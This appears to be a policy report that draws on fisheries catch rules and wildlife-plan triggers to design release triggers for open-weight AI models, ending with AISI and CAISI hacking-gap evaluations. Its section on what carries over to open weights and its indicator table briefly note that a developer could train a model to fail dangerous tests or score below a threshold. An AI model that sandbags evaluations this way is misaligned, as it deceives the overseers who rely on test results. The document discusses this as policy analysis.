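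Each run starts with a simulated stock of known size. The program generates a survey with realistic errors and feeds only that survey to the candidate rule. The rule sets a catch limit, a simulated fleet fishes, perhaps exceeding the limit, and the stock grows or shrinks. The program repeats this for every later year, then for every operating model and every candidate rule. Because each year's catch affects the next year's survey, the runs show whether a rule corrects its earlier mistakes. A forecast that kept the catch constant would exaggerate the danger by ignoring these corrections.

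No rule performs best in every simulation. One that works very well when the stock is productive may wipe it out when it isn't, so managers generally look for the rule that performs least badly across the plausible cases. Punt and colleagues recommend ranking the cases by plausibility, so that managers don't choose a rule based on a far-fetched disaster. Scientists can work out which combinations of catch and risk are possible, but it is the decision-makers' job to choose among them.

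A large exercise for the ICES workshop tested candidate sets of reference points on 64 stocks. To pass, a set had to keep the chance of falling below the limit at or below 5 percent, deliver at least 95 percent of the maximum long-term catch, and make it very likely that the stock stayed above 80 percent of its target size. The workshop still wanted more work on the simulations before ICES adopted the conclusions.

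That caution was reasonable, because a simulation can only test a rule against the possibilities built into it. The United States had to revise its rule for Pacific sardine after new data changed the estimated link between ocean conditions and the survival of young fish. Punt and colleagues say that a poor evaluation is probably less useful than an ordinary stock assessment followed by case-by-case advice.

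### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin is a large, valuable tuna that several countries fish across the southern oceans. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a total catch for its members. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) recounts that the members struggled for almost a decade to agree on a total because they disagreed about the state of the stock. In 2002 the commission began developing a formula to set the catch instead.

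When the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna adopted a harvest control rule in 2011, southern bluefin was among the most depleted tunas in the world, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2016). Some predictions had tuna stocks collapsing even if all fishing stopped. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) presents the rule as an alternative to closing the fishery. The rule was part of the first fully simulation-tested procedure that any international body had adopted for a tuna stock.

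The 2011 rule, the Bali Procedure, relied partly on counting young fish from aircraft. That survey stopped, and in 2019 the commission adopted a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure. Neither rule requires members to agree on the exact size of the stock. CCSBT runs its full stock assessments separately and calculates the catch limit from just three sources of data. Japanese longline boats supply catch rates, a guide to how common the fish are. Genetic samples reveal parents, offspring and half-siblings, from which scientists can estimate the trend in adult numbers. The third source is a count of two-year-olds. The formula is:

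next catch limit = current limit × (1 + catch-rate term + adult term) × juvenile multiplier

The juvenile count identifies fish by their DNA instead of tags. In 2017 scientists took tissue from 6,480 two-year-old fish and released them. A year later they sampled 11,932 three-year-olds from the catch and found 67 matches. The estimated number of two-year-olds was 6,480 × 11,932 ÷ 67, or about 1.15 million. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of matches, or 12 percent. The 2016 count had 20 matches, so its error was 22 percent. The procedure averages five years of counts and gives more weight to years with more matches.

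If that average is between 1 million and 2.6 million, the multiplier is 1 and has no effect. Outside that range, the multiplier falls much more sharply for low averages than it rises for high ones. An average of half the lower bound would give a multiplier of about 0.35, while twice the upper bound would give only 1.19. However, the procedure caps any change in the catch limit at 3,000 tonnes in either direction, and it normally runs once every three years. From a limit of 20,647 tonnes, the largest possible cut in one step is about 15 percent. Fishing companies can plan for changes of that size, but a sudden collapse would need a faster response.

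The stock has grown so far. CCSBT estimated in 2026 that the stock's capacity to reproduce was 28 percent of the unfished level, up from 23 percent in 2023 and well above the low point of the 2000s. The target is an even chance of exceeding 30 percent by 2035, and CCSBT now expects to reach it by 2028. Boats were fishing at about 55 percent of the rate that would give the maximum sustainable yield. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) records that the commission adopted the catch limit of 20,647 tonnes that the procedure calculated for 2024 to 2026. In October 2026 the commission agreed to 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, the largest increase the rule permits.

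The gain since 2023 is less certain than the long recovery, because the range around the newest estimate (21 to 37 percent) contains the whole of the earlier range (21 to 29 percent). Nobody can say how much of the recovery would have happened without the rule, since there is no second population of southern bluefin that the same countries fished without one. But governments that had failed for years to agree on a catch did keep accepting the results of a formula, and the stock grew while they did.

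### Exceptional circumstances

Conditions in a fishery may eventually differ from any the analysts simulated. Punt and colleagues therefore recommend that every procedure include a timetable for formal reviews and specify in advance when managers may override its result. Fisheries managers call this override provision an exceptional circumstances clause.

CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* has an unusually detailed process for identifying exceptional circumstances. Every year the commission's scientific committee checks whether new data are outside the range of the original simulations, whether the fishery has changed substantially and whether boats have caught more than the limit. It also looks for missing data and for new knowledge about the fish. Only this committee may evaluate whether circumstances are exceptional, and it must use evidence its members have reviewed at the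 meeting. The text explicitly bars "tinkering", meaning small adjustments to a catch limit because somebody dislikes it.

If the committee finds an exceptional circumstance, it must consider how serious the problem is and report in the same year. Under the clause, if the danger is that the catch limit is too high, the commission should consider only limits lower than the formula's figure. The commission makes the final decision. Every six years, the scientists review whether the procedure is still working as intended.

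An exceptional result does not automatically override the rule. In 2012 the aerial survey found so few young fish that the result was on the edge of the simulated range. The scientists asked for more analysis but recommended keeping the catch limit, because the rule had coped with runs of poor breeding in the simulations. The 2025 catch rate was high enough to count as exceptional, but in 2026 the committee judged the risk to the stock low and did not change its advice. It had calculated the new catch limit a year earlier, so the high catch rate had not inflated it.

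Under the rule that ICCAT (2023) adopted for Atlantic bluefin tuna, the commission "shall" accept the catch limits that the procedure produces unless its scientific committee identifies exceptional circumstances. A government cannot use this exception merely because it finds the limit inconvenient, though it may find another way to avoid the limit.

### Do stocks under such rules do better?

Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fishery management is composed of small, concrete actions* describes a 2021 study, led by Michael Melnychuk, that traced 288 fisheries before and after managers introduced various measures. The study found that harvest control rules helped reduce overfishing and rebuild stocks, but rebuilding plans for depleted stocks had the largest effect. Pons (2016) found that tuna and billfish stocks recovered fastest under catch limits, which supports limiting the catch but not necessarily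 using a formula to set the limit.

An earlier regional study, *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives for Western North American Groundfish Fisheries* (Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn, 2013), found a much smaller effect. It compared stocks in Alaska, British Columbia and the US West Coast, and found that control rules had little overall effect on the condition of the stocks. Stocks under a rule did stay closer to their targets and were less likely to overshoot them. But the paper describes the effect of the rules as unclear, because most of the stocks with rules were in the two American regions, which also had strong survey programs, firm enforcement and a legal requirement to stop targeting a stock once its estimated biomass fell below the lower limit. In British Columbia, the minister had more discretion.

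There was also little overfishing for a rule to prevent, since boats in these regions took fish at only 40 percent of the target rate on average. A control rule might matter far more where fleets fish close to the limit, but such places may also be the least likely to adopt one or obey it.

None of these studies assigned rules at random. Governments that adopt a formula tend to be those that can afford surveys and inspectors, and they often act when a stock is near its low point and may be about to improve anyway. Before-and-after comparisons do more to correct for the differences between governments than for the timing. The studies also depend on stock assessments, so they leave out the many fisheries that have none. Control rules probably help when managers follow them and have decent data, but how much they help is unknown. There is no good evidence that a formula works without monitoring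 and enforcement.

### What carries over to open weights

The graded response in a harvest control rule transfers fairly well to model release. As test results approach a dangerous level, a rule could require more testing, then a delay, then access for vetted users only. Developers would have less reason to contest a small difference in a score if it delayed the release by a month instead of blocking it. But the grading has to happen before publication, because the weights can't be partly published.

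Rules for open-weight models can use a buffer too, but the precautionary level has to be below the limit, because the danger comes from high capability rather than a low stock. It could be set by multiplying the limit by exp(−1.645σ). With σ = 0.3, action would start at about 61 percent of the dangerous level, but that percentage is meaningful only if the test measures capability on a suitable scale, and many tests do not. Estimating σ only from repeated runs of the same test would also make the buffer too small, because it would leave out what users later gain from fine-tuning and better tools.

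Officials could also simulate a rule before adopting it. They could take the open-weight releases of the past few years, add realistic errors to the test results available at the time, and see when each candidate rule would have been triggered and how many harmless models it would have held back. They could then try futures in which the gap between open and closed models shrinks to a few weeks or a new training method makes old tests misleading. Fisheries scientists can check their operating models against decades of catches and surveys. Nobody has a comparable record for AI misuse, so the simulations would be better at exposing bad rules than at finding the best one. A developer that knows the test can also train a model to score below the threshold, whereas publishing a survey method does not change the fish stock.

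The largest difference from open-weight release is that fishery managers can correct a mistake. If a catch limit is too high, they can lower it and the remaining fish can breed. The southern bluefin procedure can change the limit in steps of 3,000 tonnes because managers can revise it three years later. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a rule for releasing them has to rely on tests of unpublished models.

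Recovery is not certain for fish either. Some populations breed poorly once they become too sparse, and northern cod remained scarce for decades after Canada closed the fishery in 1992. ICES's later *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* recommended that managers always set the limit above the level at which poor breeding begins, if they can estimate that level.

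## What happened when wildlife agencies wrote triggers into their plans?

American land and wildlife agencies mostly use looser triggers than a harvest control rule. Their plans name a measurement and a level, but crossing the level often only gives the agency a list of possible responses, much as in NTIA's grid for open-weight models. In *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, Schultz and Nie (2012) examined how six such plans were designed and what went wrong with them.

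A trigger here is a commitment that an agency negotiates in advance, and it should limit the agency's freedom to change course. Agencies like adaptive management because it gives them that freedom, and their critics distrust it for the same reason.

In a qualitative study, Schultz and Nie read plans, impact statements and court rulings, along with the letters and legal briefs of the groups that fought over them. They picked plans with clear triggers and did not try to cover every case, so their work shows how triggers fail but not how often. The main weakness they found was enforceability. In several plans, outsiders had no sure way to make the agency monitor or act. A companion paper, *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), looked at three plans and found that none had proper controls or a set process for using monitoring results in decisions.

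The triggers varied a lot in quality. Montana's wolf plan had one of the cleanest, which bans wolf hunting and trapping when the state has fewer than 15 breeding pairs. Plum Creek, a timber company, agreed to fence every badly damaged stretch of stream on its land within nine years. If it had fenced less than half by the sixth year, it had to fence faster. Under another trigger, Plum Creek had to revise its streamside protections if logging warmed the water by 1°C, but only if the rise was statistically significant. The Pacific Rivers Council, a conservation group, objected that scientists would have to prove harm from noisy data before anything changed.

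### The deer on the Pinedale Anticline

The Pinedale Anticline is a gas field in Wyoming. It lies beneath the Mesa, a sagebrush plateau where thousands of mule deer spend the winter. In 2000 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages the federal land there, made the field its first oil and gas project under adaptive management. WyoFile, a Wyoming news site, reports that a gas company promptly sued over the legal status of the group set up to oversee the process. The suit failed in 2004, but companies had drilled hundreds of wells by then.

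In 2008, BLM issued a new plan that allowed 4,399 wells and lifted the winter limits on drilling. In return, the companies would cluster their wells, build a pipeline to replace truck traffic and stay off the edges of the field for five years. Three of the companies put up $36 million for monitoring and mitigation. The plan also included a table of triggers for wildlife.

The mule deer trigger used a baseline of 2,856 animals, the average count for the winters of 2004–05 and 2005–06. Each year BLM would calculate the percentage change in the Mesa deer count from that baseline, then subtract the change in the much larger Sublette herd so that a hard winter across the region would not set off the trigger. If the Mesa deer had done at least 15 percentage points worse than the herd, mitigation was required.

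Sawyer and Nielson (2016), in *Mule Deer Monitoring in the Pinedale Anticline Project Area*, report 5,228 deer in 2001–02, the first winter of their counts. By the time of the baseline, that number had fallen by 45 percent. The wider herd had shrunk by about 25 percent over the same years, so if BLM had applied its formula from the first count, the deer would have met the trigger before the plan existed.

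That first count was rough, with a 95 percent range of about 3,600 to 6,800, and Pinedale Online (2009) attributes the early decline to drought and severe winters as well as drilling. But BLM had reason to know about the decline. Pinedale Online's *Sublette Mule Deer Report released* (2005) quotes biologists' finding that deer on the Mesa had "significantly declined since development began". The Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership, a conservation group, accused BLM of choosing the later baseline strategically.

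The responses were weak as well. The *Wildlife Monitoring and Mitigation Matrix*, in the version BLM published with its revised draft plan, lists four in order:

1. Protect the edges of the field, for example by buying out leases or through voluntary suspensions.
2. Improve habitat in the project area, at first three acres for every acre disturbed.
3. Buy easements or property rights to protect habitat, in the field or elsewhere.
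4. Recommend that the companies and BLM consider changing the layout or pace of drilling.

Managers could turn to the fourth only after exhausting every feasible option in the first three, which was expected to take several years. The text described this delay as "certainty for the Operators". Even then, managers could only recommend a change. The Conservation Partnership sued, arguing that BLM's promises depended on the companies' consent, but a federal court upheld the plan in 2010. The court decided the case under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the effects of a decision but not to avoid them.

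### Could the monitoring see a decline?

The gas companies helped write the monitoring rules and choose the contractors. After conservation groups complained, independent biologists and statisticians reviewed the rules in early 2010. According to WyoFile, all four reviews concluded that the methods were unlikely to detect the declines that should trigger mitigation. For pygmy rabbits, the plan called for action after a 15 percent fall in numbers but gave no way to estimate the population. For pronghorn, it treated a 15 percent fall in one year the same as a 15 percent fall over many years, although losing 15 percent every year would halve a population in about four years.

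The director of the state wildlife agency said the reviewers had misunderstood some of the work on birds but conceded that the deer monitoring probably needed adjusting. The companies objected to the cost of the changes.

The deer counts support the reviewers' view, at least for modest declines. The trigger was a fall of 15 percent from the baseline, or 428 deer. The count for 2009–10 had a standard error of 325, so a true fall of 15 percent could have appeared as a small rise or as a fall of more than a third. Sawyer and Nielson enlarged their sample in 2010 from 34 survey squares to 46, and in most later winters the standard error was between 190 and 270, which is smaller but still large relative to the trigger.

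The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) responded to the reviews in January 2011 by dropping several measures from the table, including the distance that deer keep from wells and roads. *BLM Pinedale Field Office implements Anticline Adaptive Management* (2011) explains that a change in this distance did not trigger anything by itself. The table also required a 15 percent fall in deer numbers at the same time. Deer may well move away before their numbers drop, so the distance could have been a leading indicator. BLM had made it redundant by tying it to a lagging indicator, and then removed it for that reason. The agency kept collecting the data and said it could still detect harmful changes.

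### What BLM did when the trigger fired

The decline in the winter of 2009–10 was large enough for even a rough count to detect. The Mesa had 2,088 deer, 46 percent fewer than a year earlier and 27 percent below the baseline, while the wider herd was slightly above its own baseline. High Country News reported that the consultants were cautious about the cause. Mild winters might have let the deer go elsewhere, or drilling might have affected breeding and fawn survival. BLM's field manager, Shane DeForest, thought the report showed that adaptive management was working as intended.

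In February 2011, BLM responded with a proposal to continue fertilizing, thinning and reseeding vegetation on and around the Mesa. The proposal did not require any change to drilling. High Country News reports that DeForest had promised not to stop winter drilling until BLM had thoroughly tested every other treatment. He also said that mitigation lessens an impact but does not guarantee that there will be none. Richard Whitley, a former BLM official who had worked on adaptive management, replied that an agency cannot call its approach adaptive management if it reaches its indicators and refuses to change.

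Whitley was right about adaptive management, but DeForest was following the plan. The plan required BLM to choose from a list, and BLM did. It set no target for the number of deer and no deadline for changing drilling if treatments failed. Half of the $36 million, which was supposed to last 25 years, was already gone.

*Pinedale Anticline Project Area 2020 Annual Mule Deer Update* (Gold 2021) continues the counts to 2019–20, and the Pinedale Roundup, a local newspaper, reports a count from February 2022. The table leaves out several winters in which the trigger did not fire.

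| Winter | Deer on the Mesa | Change from baseline | Change in wider herd | Did the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,850 | +35% | +11% | No |
| 2009–10 | 2,088 | −27% | +2% | Yes |
| 2010–11 | 2,318 | −19% | −3% | Yes |
| 2013–14 | 2,405 | −16% | −5% | No |
| 2017–18 | 1,495 | −48% | −28% | Yes |
| 2018–19 | 2,369 | −17% | −18% | No |
| 2019–20 | 2,435 | −15% | −14% | No |
| 2021–22 | 1,787 | −37% | −10% | Yes |

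The fall to 1,495 followed the severe winter of 2016–17. Surveyors flew that winter's count in January, before most of the deaths, so the loss did not show up until a year later. *Sublette mule deer crash below matrix threshold*, in the Pinedale Roundup, describes the meeting where officials discussed the decline. BLM's new field manager said there would be "more mitigation" but nobody had a definite plan. When a resident asked which of the earlier measures had worked, Brandon Scurlock of the state wildlife agency answered, "I don't know how to measure success." He added that BLM had always predicted declines in the gas field.

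In December 2022 a board member asked what would happen after the latest trigger firing, and a state biologist answered that they would continue with projects already planned. In their update, the agencies partly blamed the gas field for the reduced deer population, but suggested that a mild winter might also have kept deer away from the Mesa. None of the responses reported after these four firings changed the drilling.

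The comparison with the wider herd also caused problems. The herd includes the Mesa deer, so a loss on the Mesa also lowers the herd figure that BLM compares it with. In 2017–18 the missing Mesa deer accounted for almost 6 of the herd's 28 points. In 2014–15 the state redrew the herd's boundaries and took in about 4,000 more deer, apparently without raising the baseline. That adds as many as 17 points to the herd's growth, more than the whole threshold.

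For 2015–16, Sawyer and Nielson calculated that the Mesa deer were 18 points behind the herd, which should have fired the trigger, but they left the column recording whether it fired blank. Gold gives a herd estimate exactly 1,000 lower, a difference that may come from a typing error. With that estimate the gap is 14 points, and Gold records "no" for whether the trigger fired.

It is still unclear how much of the decline gas drilling caused. Sawyer and Nielson thought a neighboring winter range with no gas development made a better comparison. Deer numbers there showed no significant trend over ten years, while the Mesa deer declined by 36 percent over fifteen. But counts on the neighboring range began only in 2006, when the Mesa had already lost almost half its deer, so they cannot show whether the neighboring range had the same early decline.

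### Salmon on the Columbia River

Thirteen groups of salmon and steelhead in the Columbia basin are federally protected as threatened or endangered. NOAA Fisheries, the agency responsible for them, must issue a formal opinion on whether the region's federal dams jeopardize the survival of these fish. Courts had rejected several of these opinions, so in 2009 the government added triggers to the latest one.

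The indicator was a four-year average of the number of wild adult fish. If the average fell to a level with less than a 20 percent likelihood, the agencies would look more closely. If historical data put the likelihood below 10 percent, they would turn to "rapid response actions" on dam operations, predators, fishing and hatcheries.

Washington, Idaho and Montana supported the plan, which they said had measurable goals and a schedule. Oregon argued that the triggers would fire only after salmon numbers had fallen to dangerous levels, and would then lead to plans and studies instead of help for the fish. Environmental groups added that the rapid responses were optional.

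In 2011 Judge Redden ruled the opinion unlawful because, for the years after 2013, it relied on measures that were not reasonably certain to occur. The government had not identified specific projects for those years. He sent the opinion back to NOAA Fisheries but left it in force through 2013. He accepted that an agency could list its actions and adjust them later, but he ruled that it could not "simply promise to figure it all out in the future".

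The salmon plan was at least as specific as the one at Pinedale, and its triggers rested on better statistics. The difference was that the Endangered Species Act protected the salmon but not the mule deer. The Act forbids federal agencies to jeopardize a protected species, so the judge could ask whether the promised measures would prevent that.

### When is a promise to monitor enforceable?

The Bureau of Land Management promised in a land-use plan for part of Utah that it would monitor off-road vehicles and close areas to them if warranted. An environmental group sued, saying the agency had not done so. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled against the group. It reasoned that a land-use plan is generally a statement of priorities, and that a statement in the plan that the agency "will" do something is not usually a binding commitment. Courts can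 order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but a general promise to monitor is too broad for a court to enforce this way. The Court left open the possibility that a plan could bind an agency if its commitment were clear enough, but did not make it obvious what such a commitment would look like.

Schultz and Nie found that courts are much more willing to act when monitoring is a precondition for something the agency wants to do. In another plan, BLM said it would monitor the condition of the land before authorizing grazing. When it approved grazing leases without doing so, environmental groups sued and won. The judge only had to see that a required step was missing, not supervise a monitoring program or decide whether it was good enough.

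Two plans for California's water projects show the same difference. In the plan for the delta smelt, a small protected fish, a trigger allowed a working group to meet if it saw a need. The group could then recommend changes to a second group, which could accept or reject them. A judge found this too uncertain in 2007. A year later the same judge accepted the triggers in a plan for salmon, which limited the water temperature in part of the river to 56 degrees Fahrenheit. If the water was too warm and the agencies could not comply another way, they had to reopen formal talks on protecting the fish before deciding that year's water deliveries.

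The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 made surveys for certain species a precondition for logging or other work that would disturb the ground. If surveyors found one of these species, the agency had to protect it. Jack Ward Thomas, who led the team that designed the plan, wrote that in most such cases the agency dropped the timber sale. His team had not included the surveys in its design, and he thought they were one reason the forests produced much less timber than expected. The surveys also took more time and money than planned.

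BLM later tried to remove one of these species, the red tree vole, from the survey list. The agency had said it would probably need about five years of data before changing the vole's status, but it downgraded the vole after the first annual review and dropped it the next year. The survey requirement was specific enough for an appeals court to recognize that BLM had stopped applying it to the vole. The court ruled in 2006 that BLM could not do this without a formal change to the plan and a new environmental analysis.

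Agencies often lose in court when their plans are vague. Schultz and Nie report that J.B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman reviewed 31 federal court decisions on adaptive management in 2010 and found that agencies had lost more than half. Agencies often lost because they had kept so much discretion that they could not show they would meet their legal duties. People mostly sue over plans they think they can defeat, so the figure does not mean that half of all such plans are unlawful.

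### How to write a trigger that binds

A trigger is easier to enforce if it names the measurement, the date, the action that must follow, and the permission that lapses if the measurement or action is missing. BLM could have required an independent contractor to count the Mesa deer every February by a stated method and publish the result by April. If the count was below a stated number, BLM would have had to adopt a slower drilling schedule by September. If the count or a required schedule was missing, BLM could not have issued drilling permits for the coming winter. The companies would then have had a reason to keep the monitoring funded, because a missing count would have held up their permits.

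A plan should also say what each threshold means. Yellowstone National Park set thresholds for noise and air pollution from snowmobiles, and monitoring showed that the machines had exceeded them several times. The National Park Service argued in court that the thresholds were only warnings. It lost in 2008 because it had never explained what level of harm would be unacceptable. Schultz and Nie recommend setting several thresholds, some as warnings and others as legal limits. They also recommend that agencies and others with a stake in the result not control the monitoring alone.

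Even a well-drafted trigger needs a permission that can lapse, and developers in the United States generally don't need permission to publish a model's weights. If a federal agency merely promised to test open-weight models and respond to the results, anyone trying to enforce that promise would face the same problem as the Utah group. Congress could instead forbid developers to publish the weights of certain models until they had filed the results of a named test, carried out within a set number of months. The Northwest Forest Plan suggests that such a rule would have force, but also that an understaffed testing body would delay the release of many harmless models.

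## What should be measured before a dangerous capability reaches open models?

If Congress made publication of a model's weights depend on a named test, the result would have to be available before release, and a developer should not be able to improve it without making the model safer. None of the main candidates meets both requirements perfectly.

| Indicator | What it measures | When it moves | Who can collect it | How someone could game it |
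|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the training effort | Before training starts | The developer; outsiders can only estimate | Get the same ability from better methods |
| Tests of closed models | What the best systems can do | Usually months before open models catch up | Developers, and testers they let in | Keep the strongest model private |
| Tests of open models | What one particular model can do | Before release if the developer cooperates, otherwise after | The developer first, then anyone | Train the model to fail dangerous tasks |
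| Open-closed gap | How long open models take to catch up | With each major release | Anyone who can test both kinds of model | Pick favorable tests or dates |
| Durability of safeguards | Effort needed to defeat them | Before release | Anyone with the weights | Try only weak attacks |
| Cost of use | Who can afford the capability | After the capability appears | Anyone, from prices and test runs | Advertise subsidized prices |
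| Downloads and adoption | How far a model has spread | After release | Hosting sites | Inflate the count, or share copies elsewhere |
| Recorded misuse | Harm that somebody noticed | After the harm | Victims, security firms, police | Conceal attacks |

### Training compute

Training compute is the earliest indicator available but, as DeepSeek-V3 showed, it predicts a model's capabilities poorly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score per model. Three models that scored between 147 and 150 used very different amounts of training compute. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 used about 11 times as many, and xAI's closed Grok 4 about 86 times as many. Epoch AI marks its figures for the two closed models as speculative. If they are roughly right, the EU's threshold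 of 10^25 operations separates models that perform about equally well.

Developers can also improve a model without a new main training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese company Z.ai's announcement that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Every gain, including those in hacking, came from post-training, the extra training that follows the main run. A regulator who looked only at the main run would have had no reason to test the new model. Size thresholds can also miss specialized models. NTIA noted in 2024 that some AI biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters, far too few to meet the government's definition of a model of concern.

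### Why closed models give early warning

The first developer to build a model with a given capability shows that current methods can produce it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the cost of building another such model then tends to fall quickly as algorithms and computing improve. Open-weight developers can then reach the same level with less money. NTIA calls the time they take to catch up the "policymaking runway". It thought restrictions would work best during that time, because once one open model has a capability, it may be impossible to remove it from the rest.

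Hacking provided an example in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open model, in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models with similar abilities had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in open ones being seen as dangerous. Epoch AI's hacking index gives a less alarming estimate, placing GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that was before Mythos Preview. On either assessment, tests of the closed model gave at least four months' notice before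 an open model had similar abilities.

The warning can also be wrong. AISI cautioned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A company that keeps its best model private delays the warning unless government testers have access to it. Testers also need the company's help to measure a closed model's full ability, because only the company can turn off the filters around it.

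The US framework reportedly exempts open models. That exemption would matter less if officials published the results for closed models, because those results are also the best advance information about open models.

### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI made the most detailed public measurement of the gap in hacking ability. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well.

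AISI first used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. It rated 18 as suitable for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert with more. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

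The second part used simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones," represents a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

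In the headline gap of four to seven months, the lower figure comes from short tasks and the higher from long attacks, so the range is not a margin of error. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for a trigger because better software around the model might fix the planning problem without a new model release.

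AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The July study was AISI's first public analysis, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the gap has narrowed.

Open models were also cheaper to run. A full 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so users might pay more or less.

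AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' capabilities, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. The cyber ranges probably overstate every model's capabilities, since the ranges have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results also don't show how capable the models are in biology or any other field.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

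Epoch AI has estimated the gap several times. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updates its general estimate, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives its estimate for hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and later published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

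| Who and when | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report* | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two open models | 4 to 7 months |
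| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

The choice of tests explains a lot of the variation. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, put it eight months behind. Developers tend to report the tests on which they do well, and a public test's questions may have been in a model's training data. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 fit the same pattern. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on one public hacking benchmark, but Epoch AI's index puts it half a year behind.

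Easy tests make the gap look smaller. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. A test is saturated, and cannot separate good models, once they all get nearly everything right. On CAISI's hacking challenges, the same two models scored 32 and 71 percent respectively.

CAISI combines tests of different difficulty with a method from educational testing. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

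p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. The program finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. This works well for ranking models, but a single number for ability assumes that a model good at mathematics is also good at hacking, and for a trigger that is exactly the assumption to avoid. CAISI's separate estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by two months.

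Analysts also use different start and end dates to measure the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's count when its weights were released on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. In one comparison, the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* records a gap of about ten months for Kimi K2.5 because it was the first open model to reach a certain score, although it was closer to the frontier than that. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI work on software vulnerabilities, counts from the first system to show an ability, even if the public could not use it. By that measure, open models took up to 10 to 14 months to match the first system at finding and confirming flaws, though the benchmarks it reviewed suggest about 8 months.

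AISI and CAISI used different hacking tasks and both matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which is good evidence that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on that kind of work. For a trigger, officials should choose the tests, the starting date and the stopping date in advance, and keep to them. They also shouldn't treat the lag between releases as the time until an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates that lag from the time attackers need to switch models and the time until they use the new ones against someone.

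### Testing what users could turn the model into

Only a test of the open model itself can show what a particular release would add. Outsiders can usually run such a test only after the weights are released, but some companies offer a model through their own service first. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights.

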